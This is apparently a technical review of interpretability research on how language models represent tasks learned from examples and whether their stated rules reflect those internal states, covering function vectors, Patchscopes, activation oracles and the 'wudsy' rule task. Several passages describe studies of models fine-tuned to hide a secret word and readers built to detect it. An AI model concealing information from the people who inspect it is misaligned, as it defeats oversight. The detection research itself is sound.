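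Function vectors usually still work when the prompt's wording changes. Nadaf extracted them with one template, such as "The opposite of fast is", and applied them to others, such as "antonym(fast) =". For antonyms, plurals and the past tense in the base Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. This is an easy test, though, because every template names the task.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language, and as English multiple-choice questions. The experiment tests whether the state that examples produce represents the relation itself or the relation in a particular format. It doesn't compare examples with instructions, because all the prompts contained demonstrations.

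They selected function-vector heads in the usual way, by patching, and averaged the scores over all formats. They selected a second set of heads by asking whether a head's output stays similar when the relation stays the same. For each head, they recorded the output on 1,050 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then made a second table, with a 1 for every pair of prompts that illustrated the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

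score = ρ(similarity of outputs, same relation)

An attention head scores well if its output on English antonym pairs is more similar to its output on multiple-choice antonym questions than to its output on English plurals. The sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads is a *concept vector*.

The two methods picked mostly different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, they shared none of their top 20 heads and 6 of their top 100, compared with about 2 of the top 100 by chance. The overlap was larger in Qwen 2.5 7B, where they shared 4 of the top 20 and 39 of the top 100.

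In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same question format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to reply with a word, so the letter answers in multiple-choice questions don't fully explain the grouping. Concept vectors, by contrast, grouped mainly by relation, though they kept some information about the format.

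Opiełka and colleagues then used both kinds of vector to steer the model on prompts that mixed three antonym pairs with two English-to-French translations. One of these prompts ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

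| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" probably begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French pairs made the model give the opposite in French, and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly made it start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors made it give "sweet" each time.

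### Causal but not invariant

In this study, a head is causal if inserting its usual output into a disrupted prompt makes the correct answer more likely. It is invariant if its output stays much the same when the format changes but the relation doesn't. Function-vector heads are causal but not invariant. Their output seems to represent something like "antonym, in multiple-choice form" rather than just "antonym".

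Adding a concept vector to a bare query has almost no effect, so it can't start a task that the prompt doesn't mention. It seems to amplify a relation already present in the prompt. When the prompt contained Spanish antonym pairs, concept vectors taken from English pairs made the Spanish antonym more likely, so the prompt still determined the language of the answer.

Patching within one format might have favored heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues repeated the procedure across formats. Patching still identified function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. Patching the strongest head's output from French pairs into an English prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.41. Patching from multiple-choice questions into an English prompt raised it by 0.23, but patching from English pairs into multiple-choice questions raised it by only 0.02. Later layers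 can therefore use an activation from a multiple-choice prompt to find an ordinary antonym, even though it is quite unlike the activation that an ordinary antonym prompt produces.

Concept-vector heads look like a good source for a stated rule, since "opposite" is the right description in every format. But if a model's description came from these heads and its answers came from function-vector heads, the description might not be grounded in the state that produced the answers. That depends on how the two sets of heads are connected. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it on to function-vector heads, which would give the description and the answers a common cause. They also consider it plausible that the concept-vector heads are an independent backup, partly because patching did not find them.

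### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports a task representation that examples and instructions share. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms can vary by a factor of four, depending on how the prompt presents the task. To find out why, the researchers studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, and reported their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

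They chose heads by what their outputs look like as words. Using the logit lens, they decoded each head's output at the end of a prompt and compared the ten highest-ranked tokens with a list of words that describe the task. For antonyms, the list included "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse". A head counted as a lexical task head for a given style of prompt if at least one of the ten tokens was on the list for at least 10% of the prompts. These are some examples:

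| Prompt | Head | Decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | Layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |

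The same head can thus produce words for different tasks, but for a given task it produces similar words whether the prompt contains an instruction or examples. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both styles of prompt. The researchers counted only heads that met the criterion on prompts the model answered correctly.

To test whether these heads affect the answers, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over one style of prompt and multiplied the average by a scaling factor. They then patched the result into bare queries, such as "Japan:", that the model had got wrong. Averages from examples and from instructions had similar effects. Patching recovered 10 to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

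The researchers also found heads whose outputs decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo", and called them retrieval heads. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer. They propose that lexical task heads narrow what the retrieval heads retrieve, so that the model outputs Japan's capital rather than something else it associates with Japan.

Lexical task heads also seem to track the task the model is actually doing. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the examples should pair each product with its producer, but North Korea could also be the missile's country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". On ambiguous prompts like this, fewer heads decoded to words for companies and more to words for countries. A grounded description would also have to follow the model's interpretation, even when it differs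 from the one the experimenter intended.

### Why the overlaps differ

Davidson and colleagues found that only 4 of 20 heads were common to examples and instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the lexical study found 73% in the same model. These results are compatible because they concern different heads, as the lexical task heads are largely separate from the model's top 20 function-vector heads. A model could use different heads to trigger the task from examples and from instructions, while other heads have outputs that mean "opposite" in both cases.

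Each method is also likely to miss heads that the other finds. Davidson and colleagues averaged their scores over many tasks, so a head that matters only for antonyms would rarely reach the top 20. The lexical study selected heads separately for each task but required their outputs to be readable, so it would miss a head that represents the task in another form.

Shuffled demonstrations may also hide some lexical task heads. In the shuffled prompt "England: Seoul; Korea: London; Japan:", every output is still a city. A head that decodes to "cities" could be as active there as on the normal prompt, so patching in its output from the normal prompt would change little even if the model needed that head. This would explain why such a head doesn't count as a function-vector head, though none of these studies tested the idea. The explanation fits antonyms less well, because shuffling leaves few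 pairs of opposites.

The same problem affects the comparison between formats. Shuffled demonstrations still reveal what kind of answer to give, but a Wikipedia passage doesn't. A head that supplies the kind of answer could therefore score well on instructions and badly on demonstrations while doing the same job in both. These baselines may explain some of the difference Davidson and colleagues found.

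### What the decoded words name

The lexical study's main weakness is that the researchers chose the words in advance. To check whether their choices had biased the results, they repeated the analysis with separate lists written by GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta, and found comparable heads. This reduces the concern about one team's choices, but people and models could still make the same mistake about which words describe a task.

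The threshold is low because a head needs only one matching token in ten, on one prompt in ten. Random tokens would still rarely meet it. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ten random ones would match a list of 20 on roughly one prompt in 640. But decoded tokens aren't random, and a head might produce words related to a prompt's topic without representing the task. The researchers show that a stricter threshold leaves fewer heads, so the 73% refers to heads whose decoded tokens name the task at least occasionally.

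When the prompt is an instruction, a head might also copy a word from it. For instance, "The capital city of Japan is" contains "city", and "The French translation of dependent is" contains "French". Some heads decoded to "ant" and "Ant" on antonym instructions, which look like fragments of "antonym". Copying can't explain the results for example prompts, because "narrow: wide; avoid: confront" does not contain the word "opposite".

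Many of the words pose a harder problem because they name a type of answer. By a rough count, the lists for 11 of the 17 tasks contain such words, including "company", "country", "currency", "sport" and the three target languages. A head that decodes to "cities" would be just as useful for naming a country's largest city as for naming its capital. The lists for finding a park's country and a landmark's country are almost identical.

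The control with currencies doesn't settle this, because currencies and capitals are different types of answer. A better control would compare capitals with largest cities. If patching in activations from the capitals task made the model answer "Ankara" for Turkey, and activations from the largest-cities task made it answer "Istanbul", the heads would carry more than "name a city". Liu and colleagues point out that decoding task information doesn't show which parts of a concept the model has recovered.

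The evidence is better for antonyms, because the answers have no type in common and "opposite" names the relation itself. It is also better for synonyms, where some heads decoded to "similar" and "equivalent".

In another experiment, the decoded words fit poorly with a rule that the model followed well. The prompt was "[2,5] → 2, [3,4] → 4, [1,6] →", and the model correctly chose the even number 94% of the time. The heads that the researchers list for this task decoded to words such as "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple". "Pair" is the French word for "even", but the other words suggest that the heads were representing pairs of things, which would fit any list of two numbers. When the examples were instead consistent with choosing the first number, some heads decoded to "first" and "beginning". A model that relied on the decoded words to state its rule could correctly state "take the first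 number" but not "take the even number".

### From task performance to stated rules

All these studies measured how well models performed a task, and none had the model being examined state the rule. Davidson and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B describe tasks from demonstrations, but only to produce instructions for other models, and they did not examine its activations while it wrote them.

The lexical task heads are still a promising place to look for a link. They can produce a word such as "opposite" from examples alone, and in some tasks they strongly affect the answers. But the researchers decoded them at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, not where it would be describing its rule.

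An experiment on code suggests that the information can reach the output, but also shows why such a result would be hard to interpret. The researchers amplified heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript programs. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python code in 90% of cases. At a higher strength, it only repeated the word "Python". Amplifying antonym heads might likewise make a model say "opposite" whatever it was asked, so a useful control would be to amplify the same heads while asking an unrelated question.

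## Patching a vector into a prompt that asks for a description

Language models can summarise a passage or define a word, so researchers have tried replacing the text in such a prompt with one of the model's own activations. The model can then reply in whole sentences, whereas the logit lens only ranks single tokens. If a model given the antonym vector wrote "give the opposite of each word", the vector would contain enough information for that model to state the rule.

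### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general procedure:

1. Run a model on a source prompt and save the activation h at one layer and token position.
2. Optionally transform h with a mapping f, for example to convert it between two models.
3. Write a separate target prompt that asks for a particular kind of information and contains a placeholder such as "x".
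4. Run the target prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the activation at "x" with f(h).
5. Let the model finish the run and generate text.

To get descriptions of people and places, the researchers wrote a target prompt that listed a few names with a short description of each and ended in "x". They took activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and patched them into this prompt. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6, Diana herself. The descriptions changed as the activation at "Wales" gradually incorporated the words before it.

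The logit lens is a special case of this procedure in which the vector is patched into the last layer, with no computation afterwards. Patching into an earlier layer lets the remaining layers process the vector, so the result is richer but harder to interpret. One target prompt read "The largest city in x", with "x" standing for the activation at "United States". If the model continues with "New York City", the vector may have contained the city, or it may only have identified the country while later layers supplied the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but their method guarantees that nothing else from the source prompt reaches the reply.

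Patching was significantly more accurate than a trained linear probe on six of 12 tasks of this kind and clearly worse on one. For naming a country's currency, patching was 51% accurate and the probe 18%. However, the scoring favored patching, because it counted as correct if any choice of target layer produced the answer within 20 tokens, while the probe made only one prediction.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a closely related method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. Their target prompt contains a message made of five placeholders, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They insert the activation at all five placeholders in layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. In one test, the model used activations from a text-based game to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60 to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on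 100 examples.

A model often keeps writing after it has put the vector's content into words. Given a vector for Mount Everest, it may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, when only the name came from the vector. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each word t_i:

score(t_i) = P(t_i | earlier words, vector inserted) − P(t_i | earlier words, no vector)

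Suppose, with invented numbers, that "opposite" has a probability of 0.30 with the antonym vector and 0.01 without it. The vector made the word more likely, for a score of 0.29. A test would again need an unrelated prompt as a control, in case the vector makes "opposite" more likely in any prompt.

### Describing the task or performing it

No published study appears to have tested these methods on task or function vectors taken from demonstrations. Researchers have tried them on other kinds of information, including upcoming tokens, facts about people and places, and the states of objects.

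To test the antonym vector, one could take the activation at the last arrow of "hot → cold, tall → short, plum →" and average it over many prompts to remove traces of "plum". The vector could then be patched in at the final "x" of a prompt that lists instructions for other tasks, such as "name the country's capital" and "write the word in upper case". Patching in a plural or translation vector instead should change the description to match that task, and a vector from shuffled pairs should not produce a consistent description.

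The antonym vector might make the model produce an opposite instead of describing the task. When Todd and colleagues added the vector at the end of a sentence, the model often continued with an antonym, even where the sentence called for a synonym. In a target prompt that ends in "x", the vector is added at the position where the model predicts its next word. After "write the word in upper case", the model might output "lower", the opposite of "upper". A grader would count this as a failed description, although the vector had its usual effect.

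Placing "x" earlier in the prompt, as in SelfIE, might help, since task vectors mostly work at the position just before an answer. The prompt's wording also matters. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) patched averaged activations from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, its continuation carried some information about the topic. A continuation prompt is a problem for a task vector, though, because continuing a text is also the setting in which the vector triggers its task.

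The description can also depend on the vector's strength. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) patched the output of a single model component at the word "Wales" and got the description "Tesla, Car Company". When they amplified the same vector, the description became "Royalty Title of a Woman". A function vector is also built from the outputs of components, so it might need amplifying too. Researchers who try many strengths will eventually find one that gives a sensible description, so they would need to choose the strength beforehand, using other tasks.

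Even an accurate description of the vector might not match the rule that the demonstrations follow. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* used sparse autoencoders to break task vectors into features. The feature for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense was active wherever a past-tense verb was due, even without a present-tense verb before it. "Write a past-tense verb next" would then describe the vector better than the rule does.

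Some tasks, like counting, may have no single vector to describe. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), patching a task vector worked for factual knowledge, but on a categorisation task, the kind ArticulateRules uses, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

### The nearest test: soft prompts

A soft prompt is a series of vectors that researchers place before a model's input and train until the model performs a task, without changing the model's weights. Like a task vector, it triggers a task without naming it in words, but it comes from training rather than from the model's processing of examples.

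In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a version of Patchscopes called InSPEcT to describe soft prompts for classifying text. The target prompt listed descriptions and labels for other tasks, followed by one placeholder for each vector in the soft prompt. In LLaMA 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, this often produced accurate descriptions, such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Soft prompts that made the model more accurate also gave better descriptions. The researchers left out one of their five tasks, on which accuracy and descriptions were poor.

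Ramati and colleagues also trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain labels, and asked the model which features it used to classify. When the reply contained one of these words, the model's classifications tended to be biased towards the associated label, whereas they were unbiased on average when it contained none. The descriptions therefore reflected a bias that a correct description of the task would not mention. This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest a causal test as future work.

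InSPEcT requires choosing a source layer and a target layer. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that most of the 1,024 combinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave nonsense. On their own collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels. They trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into words, and this recovered 80% of the labels on new tasks. For a soft prompt about five musical instruments, the translator named all five but added "harp, cello, banjo". It seems to have recognised the topic and filled in likely instruments, so some of the correct labels may also have been guesses.

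Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second translator on more varied tasks and used its descriptions as ordinary prompts. The descriptions retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average, so they were relevant to the tasks but far from complete.

### Readers trained on activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE rely on models that never learned to read inserted activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the insertion can put a model into states unlike those it met in training. An earlier method called LatentQA addresses this by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it with about a million training examples of three kinds:

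- Questions about a system prompt, the instructions that set an assistant's role. The activations sometimes come only from later messages in the conversation.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive.
- Predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from.

The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains placeholders and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the activation h at each placeholder becomes

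h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector to be read and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Only the direction of v matters, because the formula rescales it to the length of h. This would make it easier to read a function vector, whose natural strength is unclear.

In the main tests, the oracle had to identify information hidden in a fine-tuned model. In one test, the model's outputs hinted at a secret word without ever containing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such tests, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including questioning the model directly, although their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

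An experimenter could insert the antonym vector and ask the oracle which task the model is about to perform. The most similar questions in the oracle's training are those about system prompts. But models form partly different task states from written instructions than from examples, so an oracle that reads one kind well may read the other badly.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no prepared questions and answers. One language model turns an activation h into a text description, and a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of the variation among activations that the reconstructions capture (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*,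 2026). In tests on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, the descriptions were readable and informative.

With these autoencoders, an experimenter could test task vectors by having the first model describe the antonym vector, patching the second model's reconstruction into "fast →", and checking whether the output is still "slow". If it is, the description must have preserved the part of the vector that triggers the task. A reconstruction could explain most of the variance and still fail this test, because that part may account for little of the variance. The experimenter would also need to check that the description states the rule in plain words, because the second model could learn to decode odd phrasings.

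The descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was processing, and training does not make these less frequent. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims and made it possible to combine activations from several layers and positions. Results on all its tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

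### How trained readers fail

Activation Oracles have similar problems. In March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reported tests on reasoning by Qwen3-32B. About half of the oracle's replies were too vague to check, such as a description of the model as "uncertain about its calculations". More specific replies were often wrong. When the model was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

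Even a correct reply may not show that the oracle read the rule from the vector. More than half of the training examples ask for nearby tokens, so an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. The researchers call this text inversion. With the antonym vector, an oracle might recover "hot: cold, tall: short" and infer the rule from those demonstrations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) checked for this by giving readers the original text without the activations. On some tasks, descriptions of the activations added nothing to what the text alone provided.

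The most relevant experiment in the March study kept the words fixed while changing the model's state. Qwen worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers then probed 54 short passages that were identical in both versions, such as "No, because it's a". When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It said something was missing in 59% of the complete problems. The activations at these neutral words may have contained no information about the missing fact, so the oracle may not have overlooked anything. In another test, it detected a faint "pirate" steering vector before the generated text showed any sign of it.

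Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, give stronger evidence that an oracle can miss information that is present. They also used models that hide a secret word, and compared oracles with different training. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models that hid other words, and to 35% for those trained on a model that hid the same word. Probes could still find the word in activations inside the failing oracles, and further tests traced the failure to the later steps that turn activations into a reply.

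An oracle's own confidence is also unreliable. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words. The oracles' confidence ratings from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal, and one oracle's ratings were higher on average when it was wrong. Accuracy improved for every oracle, and more than doubled for one, when they scored 20 candidate words directly instead of using free-text answers, in which generic words such as "secret" compete with the right answer. An experimenter could likewise have an oracle choose between "opposite", "plural" and "translation", but this would be a weaker test of whether the vector's content can be put into words, since the experimenter would supply the words.

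Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced some of these faults by training oracles partly on the target model's own reasoning and giving them activations from several layers at once. The score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. In a separate test on secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. The improved oracles still hallucinate often.

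*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that a model not trained to read activations can also misdescribe a patched activation because of its habitual language patterns. Correcting for these patterns made the descriptions up to 33% more faithful.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

If a model has special access to its own states, it should explain them better than another equally capable model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to explain what internal features represent, how changes to activations affect the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. On all three tasks, models explained themselves better than other models explained them. They often lacked this ability before fine-tuning, but with 0.8% of the training examples they did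 about as well as a method that looked up the most similar known case in the full set.

The advantage may come from a shared internal format that makes the vectors easier to interpret, since explainers did better the more similar they were to the model they explained. Fine-tuning also changes the explainer, so strictly speaking it describes the model as it was before fine-tuning. These results show that a model is well placed to *learn* to describe its states, but they don't establish whether it already does so when asked for a rule.

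*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* studied explanations that are closer to ordinary statements, because the models giving them had no special training. A model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. Some models may have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning first, also showed this advantage.

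This still doesn't require the model to read the state behind its answer. Two models may infer different patterns from the same demonstrations. If Gemma works out the rule a second time, it will probably infer the same pattern as before, so its explanation will fit its own behaviour better than another model's would.

### The path from the vector to an ordinary statement

If patching in the antonym vector produced a correct description, that would show that some network can put the vector into words. The model might not use the same process when it ordinarily states the rule, and in many of these experiments it could not.

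In an ordinary run, information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can get back to the early layers only through words the model has already written. If the task state forms at layer 15, later positions can read it from layer 16 onwards, which leaves only the remaining layers to turn it into a description. Most methods for reading activations avoid this limit by inserting the vector at an early layer, so that nearly the whole network can work on it. SelfIE inserts it at layer 3, and oracles take it from deeper in the network and add it after layer 2. On the varied tasks of Kongsomjit and colleagues, InSPEcT worked best when it moved activations from layer 22 to layer 1.

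Patching into the same layer the activation came from, as in the Diana experiment, is closer to an ordinary run, but later tokens can still attend to the original "x" in the layers below the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why their descriptions got worse in later layers.

In the target prompt, only the vector carries information about the task. When someone asks the model for the rule directly, the demonstrations are still in the prompt, so the model could also work out the rule again from them. Using a trained reader differs even more from ordinary questioning, because the reader's weights have been changed specifically to make activations readable.

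Readers could still help explain an articulation gap, where a model applies a rule correctly but misstates it. If a reader recovers the right rule from the model's activations but not from the text alone, the activations contained the information, and the error probably arises when the model puts it into words. If the reader also fails, the cause remains unclear, because the reader may be unable to recover a rule that is present in the activations.

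## Testing whether a classification and its stated rule change together

If one internal state produces both a model's answers and its stated rule, changing that state should change both. Researchers can test this without a separate network that puts activations into words. One attempt uses a task from psychology in which a computer program can check a learner's answers against its stated rule.

### The "wudsy" task

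Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) showed people sets of one to five objects that differed in size, color and shape. For each set, participants picked out the objects that matched an invented word, such as "wudsy", and saw the correct answers before moving on to the next set. They had to infer the word's meaning from these answers. "Wudsy" might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set".

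The study used 112 such rules. For 34 of them, whether an object is wudsy depends only on its own features. The other 78 can also depend on the rest of the set, as "the same shape as a yellow object" does. Objects come in three sizes, three colors and three shapes, so there are only 27 kinds. For the 34 simpler rules, an experimenter can therefore list every answer a stated rule implies and compare the list with the learner's classifications.

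### People who apply rules they cannot state

Psychologists have studied a human version of the articulation gap since the 1960s, mostly with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of letters. In one example grammar from *Implicit Learning* (2023), "MTTV" and "VXVRXVT" are grammatical but "MXVT" is not. After studying grammatical strings, people classify new strings better than chance but can't state the rules. In one small experiment quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing, which was significantly above chance.

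Reber and Lewis (1977) had people study some of a grammar's strings and then rearrange scrambled letters into new grammatical strings. According to *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student report hosted by Brown University, people who did well surprisingly often could not give a formal reason for their choices or gave an irrelevant one.

It is less clear that these people had learned the grammar. Reber and Lewis counted the letter pairs in people's solutions. The counts matched the grammar as a whole better than the strings people had studied, which Reber took as evidence of abstract knowledge. Critics have attributed this to biases in the method. Someone who has learned only which letters tend to go together has no grammar to state. Similarly, a model in ArticulateRules might follow a different rule from the intended one.

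Piantadosi and colleagues also asked their participants what "wudsy" meant. The descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying. The researchers did not analyse these descriptions, so this task has no human benchmark for stating rules.

### GPT-4's labels fit the rules it states

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, described the objects in phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and gave the task to language models. They then asked GPT-4 to briefly state the rule and then label the next set of objects in a single response. GPT-4 did this for 25 sets per rule, which produced 2,800 stated rules.

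To score the statements, the researchers had GPT-3.5 convert each one into a short program that labels objects. They corrected the programs by hand for all 34 of the simpler rules and for a random 16 of the others. *Consistency* is the percentage of GPT-4's labels that agree with the program for the rule it had just stated. The researchers also measured how many of the correct labels given so far fit each stated rule. If all of them fit the last stated rule, the researchers counted that rule as a match with the true one.

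| Measure (%) | Rules about single objects | Rules that can involve the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| Known labels that the stated rule accounts for | 90.1 | 76.6 |
| Last stated rule matches the true one | 44.1 | 0 |
| Labelling accuracy, rule stated first | 93.4 | 68.7 |
| Labelling accuracy, no rule stated | 98.7 | 73.7 |

The accuracy figures cover the last quarter of the objects, where people averaged 93.2% and 79.2%. The first two figures in the right-hand column come from the sample of 16 rules.

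GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules far more often than those rules were right. Some of its final statements were neat paraphrases, while others listed combinations of features that fitted poorly:

| True rule | GPT-4's last stated rule | Known labels it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or small rectangle | 70% |
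| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% |
| The only blue circle in the set | Small blue circle | 98% |
| One of the smallest in the set | Large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle | 35% |

This agreement is much too high for two separate attempts at the same problem. On the harder rules, GPT-4's labels were right about 69% of the time and its stated rules about 77% of the time. If the errors were unrelated, the two would agree when both were right or both were wrong, which is

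0.69 × 0.77 + 0.31 × 0.23 ≈ 0.60

The estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different objects, but 95.5% is far above it. GPT-4's labels and stated rules were evidently wrong in the same places.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation is a common representation behind both the classification and the stated rule. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a link between a model's explanation and the process that produced its behaviour.

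GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so a simpler explanation is that it read its own rule and applied it to the objects. Its labels would then agree with the rule even if it had made the rule up on the spot. Stating a rule first also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about five percentage points on both kinds of rule, so when it only had to give labels, it probably relied on something that its stated rules did not fully capture.

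### Five causal graphs

The students at Brown set out to test the common-representation claim by intervening on a model's activations. They first drew five possible causal graphs, which mostly correspond to the three routes to a stated rule.

| Causal graph | Route |
|---|---|
| The examples produce one rule state, which produces both the label and the stated rule | Direct reading |
| The examples produce one state behind the label and another behind the stated rule | Fresh derivation |
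| The examples produce two states, and the label also affects the one behind the stated rule | Fresh derivation mixed with inference from answers |
| The object to be labelled affects the state behind the label | Compatible with any route |
| The stated rule affects the label | None, since the influence runs the other way |

The GPT-4 set-up allowed the last of these. The students excluded it by asking for the label before the rule, but with this order the model can infer the rule partly from its own label.

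Their choice of model is a weakness. In their preliminary tests, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B did better than GPT-4 at labelling objects and stating rules together. Small models labelled well when that was their only task, but did poorly when they also had to state the rule. The students nevertheless ran the causal tests on a small model they call "Llama 3.1 7b", presumably the 8-billion-parameter version.

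### Patches that flip the label but not the rule

The main test covered two rules, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". In one run, the model saw labelled examples, labelled a test object correctly and gave a plausible rule. In a second run, the students disturbed the vectors for the example labels until the model gave the test object the opposite label. They then patched activations between the two runs, layer by layer and a few tokens at a time, at positions after the examples and before the model's label. If the label and the stated rule changed together, they counted it as a *co-flip*.

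There were no co-flips for either rule. Many patches changed the label, but the stated rule stayed the same every time. The students say this "heavily" suggests that no single representation causes both the label and the stated rule.

The location of the effective patches makes this conclusion doubtful. For "not a circle", they were in early layers, at the tokens that name the test object. A model can change its label for a small blue circle because it follows a different rule or because it treats this one object differently. For example, early activations at the words "small blue circle" might record how the examples labelled similar objects. A patch that altered only this record would flip the label without changing the stated rule, even in a model that reads its rule directly from an internal state. For "blue or a circle", the effective patches were more spread out, which the students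 think could partly reflect disturbances unrelated to the rule.

Even if a patch did alter a rule state, the description may have used another copy at a position the students left unpatched.

The students call the results preliminary. They ran the test once per rule, and they suspect the model was too small to retain a rule while doing both tasks. They expect the classification and the stated rule to change together in larger models.

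### Changing the object or the label

Two further experiments changed the text instead of the activations. In the first, the students gave the model 15 random examples and a test object, then repeated the prompt with a different test object that should receive the same label. They did this ten times for each of five rules. The stated rule changed meaningfully in about 80% of cases, even though the examples were the same and the new object had no label.

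In the second, they let the model label the object, then changed its answer, for example from "False" to "True", before it stated the rule. The stated rule changed in about 90% of cases. This corresponds to typing "rápido" into the antonym prompt, and it is what we would expect if the model infers the rule from its answers. We would also expect it if the model derives the rule from all the text, because the swapped label acts as one more example and usually contradicts the others.

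Neither percentage has a baseline, because the students do not report how often the stated rule changes when the model runs again on the same prompt. Fifteen random examples leave many kinds of object unlabelled, so several rules may fit, and a small model might switch between them for little reason. If changing the object alone changes the rule 80% of the time, it is hard to know how much of the 90% comes from the swapped label.

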